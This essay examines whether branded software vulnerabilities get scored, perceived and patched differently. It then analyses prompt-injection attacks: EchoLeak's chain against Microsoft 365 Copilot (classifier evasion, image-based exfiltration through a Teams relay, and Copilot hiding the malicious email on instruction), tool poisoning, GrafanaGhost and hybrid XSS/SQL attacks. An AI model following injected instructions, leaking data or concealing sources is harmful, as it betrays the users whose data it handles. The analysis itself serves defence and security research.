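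Malware such as Blaster, Conficker and WannaCry accounts for 16 of the records, and 15 of those are High. The other 24 records belong to eight names that researchers made famous, and only seven of those records are High. Six are for parts of Shellshock and one is for VENOM. None of the records for Heartbleed, POODLE, Meltdown, Spectre, the KRACK attacks on Wi-Fi or the "Kaminsky bug" of 2008 is High.

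Fall and Kadobayashi suggest that emotion leads people to give higher scores to flaws that attackers have already used. A simpler explanation is that worms need flaws that let an attacker control a machine remotely, and CVSS gives these flaws high scores. Fall and Kadobayashi also count Shellshock and VENOM among the flaws that attackers used before anyone else discovered them, though researchers found both.

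A flaw can also deserve its name despite a low score. Heartbleed scored only 5.0, well below VENOM, so an administrator who trusted the scores instead of the headlines would have fixed VENOM first. Heartbleed got the full 10 for ease of exploitation but 2.9 for impact, because an attacker could read the server's memory but not change anything.

### How far do trained raters agree?

All these comparisons assume that experts can determine a flaw's severity by examining it. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) asked 196 CVSS users to score ordinary flaws without famous names. Each person scored four flaws from a set of eight, and the researchers compared how people answered each question used to calculate the score.

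One of these questions is whether the attack comes over a network or is local to the machine. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% chose "network" and 30% "local". For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, where the victim opens a malicious document, about 60% chose "local" and 40% "network". Another question is whether the victim has to do anything. In a stored cross-site scripting attack, malicious code sits on a web page and runs when someone visits. The official answer is yes, because the victim has to visit the page, but only 58% agreed. The coefficient of agreement for that question was 0.02, and anything up to 0.2 counts as "very poor".

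Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same items again, mixed in with two they hadn't seen. Of them, 68% gave a different severity rating from before. This figure evidently includes anyone who changed just one rating, since between 34% and 56% changed their rating for any single item. One item in each pair was a missing safeguard, which is awkward to score with CVSS, but people also changed their ratings of the ordinary flaws about 40% of the time.

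Participants with more years of CVSS experience did not follow the official guidance any better. Consulting the guidance while scoring did help, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

No brand name caused any of this disagreement. A study of whether names raise severity scores would need many raters to detect an effect among differences this large. Still, people who disagree about whether an Acrobat flaw is medium or high severity can tell that Heartbleed was more serious than Grinch.

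### Does a name make a flaw seem more dangerous?

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same software flaw with and without a nickname and asked them how dangerous it was. The closest research is about the names of food additives and amusement-park rides.

In *If it's difficult to pronounce, it must be risky*, Song and Schwarz (2009) started from the idea that words that are easy to read or pronounce feel familiar, and familiar things feel safe. They asked people to judge supposed food additives from their names. People rated those with difficult names as more harmful, and a statistical analysis suggested that this was because the additives seemed newer. In another study, people expected amusement park rides with difficult names to be more exciting and more likely to make them sick.

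If Song and Schwarz's finding applied to software, the name "Heartbleed" should have made the bug seem more familiar and less dangerous than "CVE-2014-0160" did, because it is much easier to say. That would be a problem for critics of branding. But Song and Schwarz studied how easily people process a name, whereas critics of bug names worry about what the words mean. "Heartbleed" could make the bug seem less dangerous because it is easy to say, and more dangerous because it suggests blood.

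The original effect may also be specific to the names in the experiment. Bahník and Vranka (2015), in *If it's difficult to pronounce, it might not be risky*, got the same result in four studies that used Song and Schwarz's names, but the effect disappeared when they made up new ones. The journal article of the same title also reports that the effect depended strongly on which names people saw. Even with a thousand participants, an experiment that tests only ten names provides rather little evidence about names in general.

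The dispute over bug names relies on a few cases, such as Heartbleed, Shellshock and Badlock. Each name came with a different bug and different press coverage, so these cases can't isolate the effect of the name. Frightening names could plausibly make flaws seem more dangerous, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Do branded flaws get more attention?

Attention is easier to measure than perceived risk. Red Hat has a web page for each CVE identifier and treats the number of views as a rough sign of customers' concern. Many of the most-viewed pages were for flaws, branded and unbranded, that Red Hat had discussed in its reviews. Red Hat also noticed that after Heartbleed and POODLE, customers took an interest in almost any OpenSSL flaw, however minor.

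Branding may also have created work for Red Hat. The company put a banner on every page of its customer website and ran an email campaign for both Ghost and VENOM. It did this for VENOM even though its products blocked the worst attack by default. Its report mentions no such campaign for the JBoss flaw rated Critical.

Names probably didn't make Red Hat's patches arrive sooner. The company released fixes for Ghost and VENOM on the day the flaws became public, but it did the same for unbranded flaws in BIND, which looks up internet addresses, and in libuser, which manages user accounts. The fix for FREAK, which also had a name, took a few weeks. Software companies often hear about a flaw before the public does, and a patch released on the day of the announcement can't be a response to the publicity.

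If publicity speeds up repair, then, it probably does so mainly among the people who have to install the patches.

### How quickly did people fix Heartbleed?

The fullest measurements come from *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues. Starting two days after the announcement in April 2014, they repeatedly scanned the million most popular websites and samples of all public internet addresses. They sent each server an empty heartbeat message, which patched servers ignored and vulnerable ones answered with random padding. This let them identify vulnerable servers without reading the servers' memory.

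The most popular sites patched quickly. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, and five still were after 22 hours. Within 48 hours, none of the top 500 was still vulnerable. Among encrypted sites in the top million, 11.5% were vulnerable on 9 April and 3.1% on 4 June, with most of that drop in the first two weeks.

Across all public addresses, the share of vulnerable servers fell from 6.0% to 1.9%. Ten networks held more than half of the vulnerable machines, so a few companies had a large influence on this figure. The share nearly halved between 22 and 23 April, when a handful of hosting companies, including Minotavar Computers, patched many of their servers. The fall therefore partly reflects the actions of a few companies rather than thousands of administrators responding to the news.

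Durumeric and colleagues judged how quickly administrators patched Heartbleed by comparing it with a 2008 flaw in the version of OpenSSL supplied with Debian, a kind of Linux. The earlier flaw made encryption keys so predictable that an attacker could try every possible one. It was comparably severe but had no brand. Administrators patched Heartbleed somewhat faster, and the researchers think the publicity helped, "although the exact causes are difficult to determine".

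Caution about this comparison is justified because the two bugs are six years apart, and the Debian one took more work to fix, since everyone affected had to replace their keys as well as patch. The comparison also starts 8.7 days after each announcement, so it leaves out the earliest patching.

Heartbleed could also require new keys, and administrators replaced keys much less often than they patched. A website proves its identity with a certificate that depends on a private key, and Heartbleed could leak that key. A careful administrator therefore had to patch the server, get a new certificate with a new key, and have the old certificate revoked. Of the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, although 73% of the vulnerable servers had a patch by then. Of the sites that did get a new certificate, 14% reused the old private key, so anyone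 who had stolen that key could still impersonate them.

*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) gives a slightly better figure. Three weeks after the announcement, administrators had reissued fewer than 27% of vulnerable certificates and revoked fewer than 13%. The 10% figure is probably lower because it leaves out sites that acted in the first two days. Revocations dropped sharply at weekends, even just after the announcement.

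Heartbleed was widely known, yet most administrators didn't revoke the certificates it may have exposed. Publicity doesn't make a repair cheaper or easier to understand. CloudFlare, which runs security services for many websites, estimated that revoking all its customers' certificates would cost about $400,000 a month in extra traffic.

Attackers follow the news as well. Durumeric and colleagues found no attempts to exploit Heartbleed in their network records from before the announcement, and saw the first one 21 and a half hours after it. Some of the later apparent attacks came from services that let people test their own sites, but the timing shows that defenders had little time to patch before attempts began.

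### What happened when researchers emailed the stragglers?

Three weeks after the announcement, the same team ran an experiment on about 150,000 servers that were still vulnerable. They looked up the address for reporting abuse on each network and divided these contacts at random into two groups. On 28 April they emailed each contact in the first group a list of the vulnerable machines on its network, an explanation of the bug and a link to a repair guide. They emailed the second group on 7 May.

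After eight days, 39.5% of the contacts who had received the email had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of those who hadn't, a relative difference of 47%. Contacts counted as having begun if they had patched only one machine on their list. The second group caught up after getting its own emails, and both groups levelled off at around 57%.

Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause and effect than anything else in this debate, but it shows the effect of emails, not names. A short survey also suggests why some servers were still unpatched. The team sent it to people who had replied positively, and all 17 who answered said they already knew about Heartbleed and had taken some action. Most commonly, they had missed these servers in their own scans or had no direct control over them. A memorable name doesn't help someone who already knows about the bug find the machines that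 have it. But 17 people who had replied positively are unlikely to be a representative sample, and people who had never heard of Heartbleed may have been less likely to write back.

The experiment also can't show that the name was useless, because both groups had been exposed to three weeks of Heartbleed news. Durumeric and colleagues ask whether the high response depended on the bug's infamy. Without it, recipients might have ignored an email from strangers about CVE-2014-0160.

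### Why did some machines stay vulnerable for years?

The number of servers vulnerable to Heartbleed continued to fall slowly through the summer. CERT.at's *Heartbleed in Österreich* (2014), a report by Austria's computer emergency team, counted 1,850 vulnerable web servers and 1,000 vulnerable mail servers under the .at domain on 19 April. By the end of July, 740 web servers and 520 mail servers were still vulnerable. According to Red Hat, the search engine Shodan found over 200,000 vulnerable devices on the internet in 2017, and Heartbleed was still around in 2019.

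Many of these machines may have had no administrator who could fix them. When Durumeric and colleagues prepared their emails, 56% of the vulnerable machines they had found were embedded devices (computers built into other equipment). They left these devices out of the emails because the owners probably had no way to install a patch. Products with the bug included printers, security cameras and a till system.

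Red Hat cites the 200,000 devices that remained vulnerable to Heartbleed to argue that branding doesn't help people fix flaws faster. Fame wasn't enough to get every device patched, but it may still have made a difference, because even more devices might have stayed vulnerable if Heartbleed had only had a number.

### What did the attention do for OpenSSL?

Publicity can also lead to repairs that a count of patched servers doesn't include. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) examines what happened to OpenSSL itself. Before Heartbleed, the project had no full-time developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although its code helped protect a large share of the web. It had almost 1,500 unresolved issues and no policy for handling vulnerabilities.

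After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up a fund for important open-source projects, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit. Donations paid for two more developers. The number of people contributing code to OpenSSL rose from 51 in the 16 years before Heartbleed to 554 in the five and a half years after it, though about 60% of the later group made just one contribution.

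Walden measured the change with a regression discontinuity design. The idea is to fit one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it, and to see whether the second line starts at a different height. For a measurement *y* in month *t*, with the event at month *c*, the model is:

*y* = α + τ*D* + β₁(*t* − *c*) + β₂*D*(*t* − *c*) + ε

*D* is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, so τ is the jump and β₂ is the change in slope. ε is the difference between the data and the fitted lines. The level before Heartbleed was about 46 code changes per month, and the jump was about 122.

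People also found far more bugs. OpenSSL averaged four reported vulnerabilities a year before 2014, then had 91 from 2014 to 2016. Only five of these were in code written after Heartbleed, so most were already there. The count rose while OpenSSL was improving, so it was a misleading measure of the software's security. From 2017 to 2019 the count fell to about seven a year, and the average severity score was 4.2, down from 5.6 before Heartbleed.

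For measurements of the code itself, such as its size and complexity, Walden chose the break by looking at the graphs and put it at February 2015, ten months after Heartbleed, so it is unsurprising that the model finds a jump there. But Walden also checked the date against the developers' own report from the time, which said they had reformatted their entire code that month. The jump in activity shows that something changed in April 2014, but it is hard to tell whether the severe bug, its famous name or the heavy press coverage was responsible, because all three arrived together. Walden doesn't compare OpenSSL with a similar project that had a severe bug but no logo.

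Still, the donations are the best evidence for publicity in the Heartbleed data. Administrators needed only a patch and a warning, and the warning could have identified the bug by its CVE number. Donors had to learn that an obscure project was in trouble, and a name and a website more plausibly helped with that.

### How could anyone isolate the effect of a name?

Comparing how quickly people patch branded and unbranded flaws does not isolate the effect of a name, because researchers choose which flaws to brand. They have good reason to choose serious ones in widely used software, which administrators would hurry to fix anyway.

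Suppose that people take 20 days on average to patch branded flaws and 60 days to patch the rest. It is tempting to credit the names with saving 40 days. But if people would have patched the same branded flaws in 25 days without the names, the names saved only five days and the other 35 come from the choice of flaws. In general, writing *Y*₁ for the time a flaw takes to patch with a name and *Y*₀ for the time it takes without one:

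observed difference = average of (*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) for branded flaws + (average *Y*₀ for branded flaws − average *Y*₀ for unbranded flaws)

The first term is the effect of the names, and the part in the final brackets is the selection bias. Nobody can observe *Y*₀ for a branded flaw, so researchers have to estimate it from unbranded flaws that are as similar as possible.

The choice of software alone can outweigh every other influence on patching speed. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, which draws on data from nearly 500 organisations, reports that they take about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products, but over 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP products. Comparing a branded Windows flaw with an unbranded Linux one would therefore show a very large difference even if the name had no effect.

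Exploit code also makes it hard to tell whether a name affects patching. According to Cyentia, flaws with public exploit code are exploited nearly 15 times as much as flaws without it, and a famous flaw may be more likely to attract people who write such code. Administrators might then be reacting to the attacks rather than the name. But Cyentia also found that releasing exploit code before a patch exists doesn't lead to earlier repair, so even a clear sign of danger may not make people patch faster.

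Comparisons can also understate a name's effect. Spectre and Meltdown were processor design flaws that were very complicated to fix, so a slow response to them is little evidence about the effect of their names. And if Heartbleed made people more careful about every OpenSSL flaw, as Red Hat's page views suggest, then comparing it with a later OpenSSL flaw would understate the effect of its fame.

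A fair comparison of patching speed would pair each branded flaw with unbranded ones from the same company and about the same time. The paired flaws should belong to the same weakness class, give an attacker similar powers, and have a patch available on the day they were announced. Exploit code should have been public by then for all of them or for none. Researchers would then scan the affected machines and record how long it took for half of them to get the patch.

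Matching the flaws on later press coverage would remove part of the name's effect, because coverage is one of the main ways a name is supposed to work. Matching on severity scores assigned after the publicity would be risky for the same reason.

Badlock nearly provides such a comparison. Microsoft published its fix alongside 12 other bulletins, some of which covered more serious flaws. Records from organisations that could install the patches separately would show whether they installed the Badlock one first. They might also show whether the other 12 waited longer than patches in an ordinary month, which was Gorelik's complaint about the hype. But this would measure the effect of the whole Badlock campaign, including its three weeks of suspense, rather than the effect of the name alone.

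To test the effect of a name alone, researchers could repeat the email experiment with a little-known flaw. Every contact would get the same list of vulnerable machines and the same advice, but a random half of the emails would give the flaw's nickname as well as its CVE number. CERT/CC's bot, Vulnonym, could supply the nicknames. With about 2,300 contacts in each group, as in the Heartbleed experiment, and about a quarter of them patching anyway, a difference of four percentage points would probably be detectable. The researchers would then have to repeat the test with a dozen other flaws and names, because the first result might apply only to that flaw and that name.

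## Is a named prompt-injection attack a new vulnerability or another instance of a known one?

Getting people to patch faster only helps if there is something to patch, which is hard to judge with prompt injection. Every prompt-injection attack exploits the same limitation of language models, and nobody knows how to remove it, but companies keep fixing individual attacks. So an engineer who hears that the latest attack is "just prompt injection" may still have a bug to fix.

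### Five points of comparison

Jacobs and Manion's definition of a vulnerability, which separates the fault from the conditions and the security failure, is a useful start for judging whether a prompt-injection attack is new. But it leaves out the repair, which can differ between two attacks with the same fault. It also helps to separate the attacker's way in from the other conditions, since a company may filter one route and overlook another. That makes five questions:

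1. Root cause: what underlying flaw does the attack exploit?
2. Way in: how does the attacker's text reach the model?
3. Conditions: what else has to be true, such as the victim clicking on something?
4. Effect: what does the attacker gain?
5. Repair: what does somebody have to change to stop the attack?

This is a rough working list, not an industry standard. People could reasonably disagree about where one point ends and the next begins. The list is mainly useful when one side of an argument is comparing root causes and the other is comparing repairs.

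### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant for office workers. When an employee asks a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant material and gives what it finds to a language model along with the question. This design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), makes the answers more useful, but it can also pass emails from strangers to the model.

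In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the startup Aim Security, published an attack on Copilot called EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how it got past Microsoft's defences one at a time. The attacker first sends an employee an email that contains instructions. Microsoft had a classifier to catch such emails, but Aim Labs worded the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let them through.

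The email then sits in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it. If Copilot looks for passages close in meaning to the user's question, it will retrieve an email about one subject only when someone asks about that subject. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email with sections on many common workplace subjects, such as leave and training new staff, and repeated the instructions in each section.

The instructions tell the model to put the most sensitive information it can see into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers, but Microsoft's filter recognised only the more common of the two ways to write a link in Markdown, the formatting language Copilot uses. The user would still have had to click a link, so Aim Labs used an image, which the browser loads automatically.

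The last obstacle was that Microsoft had set up the Copilot page so that browsers would load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and had a service that would fetch any web address included in a request. The browser requested the image through Teams, which passed the request to the attacker with the secret inside it. Aim Labs had already found a similar relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but that one worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

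The email also included an instruction to its "recipient" never to mention the email, with compliance given as the reason. Copilot followed it, so the employee would not have seen where the answer came from.

### What was new about it?

In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025), a commentary on Ravia's report of the same title, Willison calls the attack "an extended variant" of leaks already seen in a dozen products. He is clearly right about the root cause, and Ravia agrees that the best existing label is indirect prompt injection.

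The official record doesn't treat EchoLeak as a new kind of flaw either. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the copy of the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies it as command injection. The more recent copy, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), classifies it under the even broader category of injection. Neither copy uses CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection that MITRE had added seven months before EchoLeak became public.

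EchoLeak's effect was familiar too. Willison's list of Markdown exfiltration cases goes back to April 2023 and includes one in Microsoft Copilot from August 2024, ten months before EchoLeak. Email was also an obvious route for the attack, since anyone can send a message to a mailbox that an assistant reads.

Ravia's best argument for EchoLeak's novelty is that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or file, or let the attacker steal only very limited data. EchoLeak had neither restriction. The attacker needed only an email address and could get anything in the material that Copilot had gathered. This makes the attack much more practical, but it doesn't make EchoLeak a new class of flaw.

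EchoLeak added more useful information about the repair. Willison recommends fixing Markdown leaks by either limiting the domains that images can come from or not displaying images at all. Microsoft had already limited the domains, but EchoLeak showed that this fix fails if any approved domain forwards requests elsewhere. A company that knew about the earlier leaks and followed the standard advice could therefore still have been vulnerable.

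That lesson applied beyond Microsoft. Willison's collection *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes a leak in January 2026 from Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. A form can save data that arrives in an ordinary page request, so an attacker could have the victim's emails sent to a form the attacker controlled. In the same month, researchers found that Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect only to a short list of domains, which included Anthropic's own. The attacker supplied a key to their own Anthropic account and had Claude upload the victim's files there.

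Although these attacks used neither Teams nor the less common kind of Markdown link, studying EchoLeak would have given a Superhuman engineer a good reason to check the list of approved domains for services that could store or forward data. The engineer would not have had that reason from hearing only that EchoLeak was another prompt injection.

Closing that gap doesn't stop every leak. In July 2026 Willison wrote about an attack by Ayush Paul on the ordinary Claude chatbot. The chatbot's web tool could not visit an address made up on an attacker's instructions, but it could follow links on a page it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic said it already knew of the problem, and stopped the tool from following such links. The attack had the same root cause and effect as EchoLeak,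 but neither a better link filter nor a stricter list of image domains would have helped.

Some attacks give the vendor even less to fix. Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document that made Copilot copy them into any new document it drafted from the first one, so they could spread from file to file. He gave Microsoft 144 days before publishing, but Willison reports that there was still no fix for the whole class of attack. Microsoft could fix the faulty filter and the relay that EchoLeak used to send data out, but Måløy's attack used Copilot's normal ability to copy text between documents, which Microsoft can't remove without making Copilot much less useful.

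### What was EchoLeak the first of?

Ravia's title uses the word "first", and what the word applies to varies. His summary calls EchoLeak the "first known zero-click AI vulnerability". A zero-click attack requires no action from the victim, such as opening a link.

The term slightly overstates the attack here, because an employee still has to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), assumes that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally. That is a safe assumption about people who have it, so an attacker could wait for such a question.

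The claim that EchoLeak was "first" is doubtful if it covers all AI systems. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) describes Morris-II, a worm made of prompts that spreads through AI email assistants without user interaction, which its creators published in 2024. Ravia makes a narrower claim in the questions and answers at the end of his report. He says EchoLeak is the first such attack on a widely used generative AI product to require no specific user behaviour and not restrict what the attacker can take. Morris-II doesn't refute this, because it was a laboratory demonstration.

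The narrow claim is about the conditions for attacking one type of product. It doesn't imply that the weakness is new or that nobody had stolen data this way before. These qualifications are easy to omit. Fortune (2025), which had the story in advance, reported the first known zero-click attack "on an AI agent" and left out the limits on product and data.

Ravia also calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on an LLM application that adversaries could weaponise. This is hard to accept after two years of demonstrations against ChatGPT, Slack and other products. Reddy and Gujral similarly claim that prompt injection was largely considered theoretical before EchoLeak because nobody had confirmed a real breach, but nobody has confirmed one through EchoLeak either. If a working demonstration against a commercial product makes an attack practical, the earlier attacks were practical too.

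### Does "LLM Scope Violation" name anything new?

Aim Labs named the technique behind EchoLeak "LLM Scope Violation". Ravia defines it as instructions from an untrusted source making the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an email from outside the company made the model look through the company's internal information. He compares this to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged program to fetch things for it.

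Ravia doesn't deny that this is prompt injection, but he argues that defenders need smaller categories. He gives the example of stack overflows, which are one kind of buffer overflow. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold, and the excess spills into adjacent memory. When this happens on the stack, the excess can overwrite the address the program goes to next. Programmers can place a known value, called a canary, in front of that address and check whether it has changed. This check works for stack overflows but not for buffer overflows in general, so the narrower term helped people find a defence.

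Willison wrote, "I don't think this is a new pattern", and he didn't think it particularly needed its own term. He sees it as the old problem that a model can't reliably identify the source of the text it processes. A model that could do so would not treat a stranger's email as authority to disclose the contents of a private file.

The definition also covers much more than EchoLeak. Any attack on Willison's list in which an outsider's text made a chatbot leak the user's data would count as a scope violation. This weakens the claim that the technique is new, but not Ravia's argument about defences, since stack overflows also existed before anyone invented stack canaries.

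The term would be worth having if it led to a defence as specific as the canary. Ravia says the "core red flag" in the email was its reference to information outside the email. But legitimate emails routinely do the same. A customer who writes "please send me the price we agreed last week" is also asking for information from elsewhere in the mailbox. A filter for such requests would either block many ordinary business emails or depend on a guess about the sender's intentions.

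A better option is to track where text came from. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and include outside emails only when the user asks. This follows from the idea of a scope violation, and it would stop EchoLeak even if the attacker's wording was perfect. But tracking the source of text doesn't depend on the term "scope violation." McHugh and colleagues say their company, Preamble, had already patented a method of tagging trusted and untrusted instructions.

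Reddy and Gujral use Aim Labs' term and call EchoLeak "a new type of AI-specific exploit", but they also match every step of the attack to existing categories. They classify the email as prompt injection and the Teams relay as server-side request forgery, an established web flaw in which an attacker gets a server to make a request for them. This supports the more modest claim that Aim Labs chained known weaknesses into a working attack.

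Reddy and Gujral used only public information and ran no experiments, so their study can't show which defences work. One passage nevertheless describes their table of defences as if it recorded "our tests". They expect stricter limits on outgoing requests to stop the leak, but they don't expect separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt to stop it.

Aim Security also had a commercial interest in the term, since it has developed guardrails against scope violations, according to Ravia's report. The term may still be useful, but this interest is a reason to ask what the guardrails detect that a good defence against indirect prompt injection would miss. Other people have also made the claim bigger. Ravia's summary introduces a new "exploitation technique", while an article from the United Nations University calls it "a new class of security flaw".

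### How serious was it, and did anyone use it?

EchoLeak was severe even though its root cause was old. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, which is critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5, which is high. According to GCVE's copy of the record, both gave it 3.9 for ease of exploitation, but Microsoft gave it 4.7 for impact and the NVD gave it 3.6.

Part of the disagreement is over whether the attack let someone alter data as well as read it. Microsoft thought that it did, to a small degree. The other part is about whether the damage spread beyond the component that had the flaw, which CVSS calls a change of "scope". If the scope is unchanged, CVSS adds the two numbers, and if it has changed, CVSS also multiplies the sum by 1.08:

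NVD, scope unchanged: 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5

Microsoft, scope changed: 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) ≈ 9.3

The scoring system could therefore already record that an attack had crossed a security boundary, although its "scope" means something different from Aim Labs'. But two competent teams disagreed about whether EchoLeak had crossed one.

In June 2026 the security company Varonis announced SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search. The Next Web reports that one click on a genuine microsoft.com link could have let an attacker steal a user's emails and files. Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but scored it only 6.5, below the NVD's 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). For EchoLeak, Microsoft's score was higher than the NVD's. Microsoft therefore rated SearchLeak far less severe than EchoLeak,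 although the NVD gave both the same score.

There is no sign that attackers used EchoLeak. Aim Labs reported it in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and it became public on 11 June. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and three days after publication CISA recorded its exploitation status as "none".

The automated forecast in GCVE's record of EchoLeak doesn't help a company decide whether Copilot is safe, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw for every customer about 18 months earlier. In November 2026, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimated a chance of about 7% that attackers would use EchoLeak in the next 30 days, which was higher than its estimate for 94% of other flaws.

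### Indirect prompt injection, 2023

"Indirect prompt injection" is the clearest example of a prompt-injection name that added information. Greshake and colleagues presented the idea in 2023, and Reddy and Gujral summarise their work as showing that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its rules.

The root cause was already known. Preamble says it discovered prompt injection in May 2022 and reported it to OpenAI. Willison, who named it that September, says he did not discover it. But in the early examples, such as the translation app that recites a pirate poem, the attacker was usually the user.

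Once the instructions could be placed in a web page, the attacker no longer needed access to the chatbot and could steal from its users instead of just embarrassing its developer. Checking what users typed was no longer enough, because the malicious text came from the page. Willison recommends designing AI agents so that untrusted text they have read cannot trigger any consequential action. A developer worried only about mischievous users would have had little reason to build an agent that way.

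### Tool poisoning, 2025

Tool poisoning is harder to classify as new or known. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024, is a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools. Each tool has a description, written for the model, of what it does and how to use it. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs pointed out that a tool's developer could hide malicious instructions in this description. The model reads all of it, while the user may see only a name or a short summary.

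This is also indirect prompt injection, and the attacker can do whatever the assistant has permission to do. But here the instructions arrive with something the user chose to install. The model may also follow them without ever using the tool, because the tool's description is in its prompt from the start.

Another attack from Invariant Labs, published a month later, shows why the difference matters. GitHub's official MCP tool let an assistant read a programmer's private projects and propose changes to public ones. A stranger could post a public issue asking for more information about the programmer, and the assistant would put details of the private projects into a public proposal. Willison uses this as an example of the "lethal trifecta", his term for a system that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

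GitHub's tool was not poisoned, so inspecting its description would not have prevented the leak. Inspection is a sensible defence against a poisoned tool. The assistant can show the user the full description and ask for approval again if it changes. A programmer who called both attacks "MCP prompt injection" might fix one and assume the other was fixed too. The separate name "tool poisoning" is therefore useful, even though the attack is less novel than indirect prompt injection was in 2023.

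### GrafanaGhost, 2026

GrafanaGhost is much harder to defend as new. Grafana, which companies use to monitor their computer systems, has an AI assistant that can read their logs. In April 2026 Noma Security announced that an attacker could use the assistant to steal data. SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* explains that the attacker delivers malicious instructions to the assistant through a log entry. A particular keyword makes the model treat the instructions as legitimate, and the assistant then tries to display an image whose address contains the victim's data.

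Grafana blocked images from outside domains, but the function that checked image addresses had a bug. CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* explains that the check accepted a certain form of address as safe, while the browser treated it as a request to the attacker's server.

Bradley Smith, deputy security chief at BeyondTrust, told SecurityWeek that leaking data through displayed content is a well-known method. GrafanaGhost supports his point, because it has the same root cause and effect as EchoLeak, and both attacks exploited a filter that misread an address written in an unusual form. Log entries are a less common way in than email, but Thacker had already used instructions hidden in logs as an example in 2025. GrafanaGhost was a new vulnerability in the sense that Grafana had a bug to fix, which it fixed, but the makers of other products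 could learn little from it that they couldn't have learned from EchoLeak.

Noma and Grafana disagreed more sharply about the conditions the attack required. Noma said it ran silently in the background, with no user interaction. Joe McManus, Grafana's security chief, replied that the user would have to "repeatedly instruct" the assistant to follow the malicious instructions, even after the assistant had warned about them. According to a summary on the programmers' news site daily.dev, Noma insists that the attack took fewer than two steps and produced no visible warning.

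According to McManus, an attacker would need an extraordinarily cooperative victim, while Noma says someone could lose data just by asking about the logs. Both sides have an interest in the answer, but a recording of the attack on an unpatched copy of Grafana could settle most of the dispute. The technique's age doesn't affect which side is right, so "that's a well-known method" is a poor answer to a claim about severity. Grafana says there is no evidence that anyone has exploited the bug.

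### Do two old attacks make a new one?

McHugh and colleagues argue in *Prompt Injection 2.0* that the danger has changed because attackers can now combine prompt injection with older attacks on websites. They call these combinations "hybrid threats" and say that neither traditional security tools nor AI-specific defences can deal with them alone.

One example uses the chatbot DeepSeek for cross-site scripting. The prompt contains malicious code in an encoded form that looks like gibberish. DeepSeek decodes the code and includes it in its answer. The web page then runs the code, which gives it access to the user's login token. A filter that checks only what users type could miss the attack, because the text becomes dangerous only after the model decodes it.

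The combination is real, but "2.0" makes it sound newer than it is. One of the paper's examples, in which a prompt caused malicious code to run, has a 2024 CVE number. EchoLeak was also a hybrid because it relied on a faulty link filter and an insufficiently restricted relay. The combined attacks are also more closely related than "hybrid" suggests. Willison traces cross-site scripting to the same root cause as SQL injection and prompt injection.

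The evidence that hybrids are a growing danger is thin. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that few studies measure how often these attacks succeed in practice. All three work for Preamble, and their paper presents the company's patented technology as part of the solution.

A combination should be called new only if the old repairs no longer work. In the DeepSeek case they still do. Web developers have known for decades that they should make untrusted text harmless before displaying it. They now have to treat the model's answers as untrusted text too, which they may have overlooked.

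In the paper's database example, an application lets a user ask a question in plain English and has a model write the SQL command that looks up the answer. A malicious user can tell the model to ignore its instructions and list every active payment account. Programmers usually prevent SQL injection by writing the command in advance and leaving slots for the user's input, which the database treats only as data. That doesn't work here because the model writes the whole command. The developer has to make the database limit what the model can access, whatever command it writes. Both root causes are old, but in this case a team that had applied the usual protection against SQL injection would still be vulnerable.

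## How much of a newly named jailbreak is new?

Comparing attacks by root cause, entry point, conditions, effect and fix works well when there are only a few. New jailbreaks appear too quickly for that, and most don't exploit a specific bug. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure originality across many jailbreaks at once, by breaking each one into smaller tricks and checking how many of those were already known.

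### Adversarial Déjà Vu

The most direct attempt to answer this question is *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a 2026 paper by Dabas and colleagues at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They hypothesize that new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of "adversarial skills" from earlier ones. A skill is a component of an attack, such as giving the model a character to play or hiding a request in a code. A jailbreak that has the model play a spy who answers in Morse code would use both.

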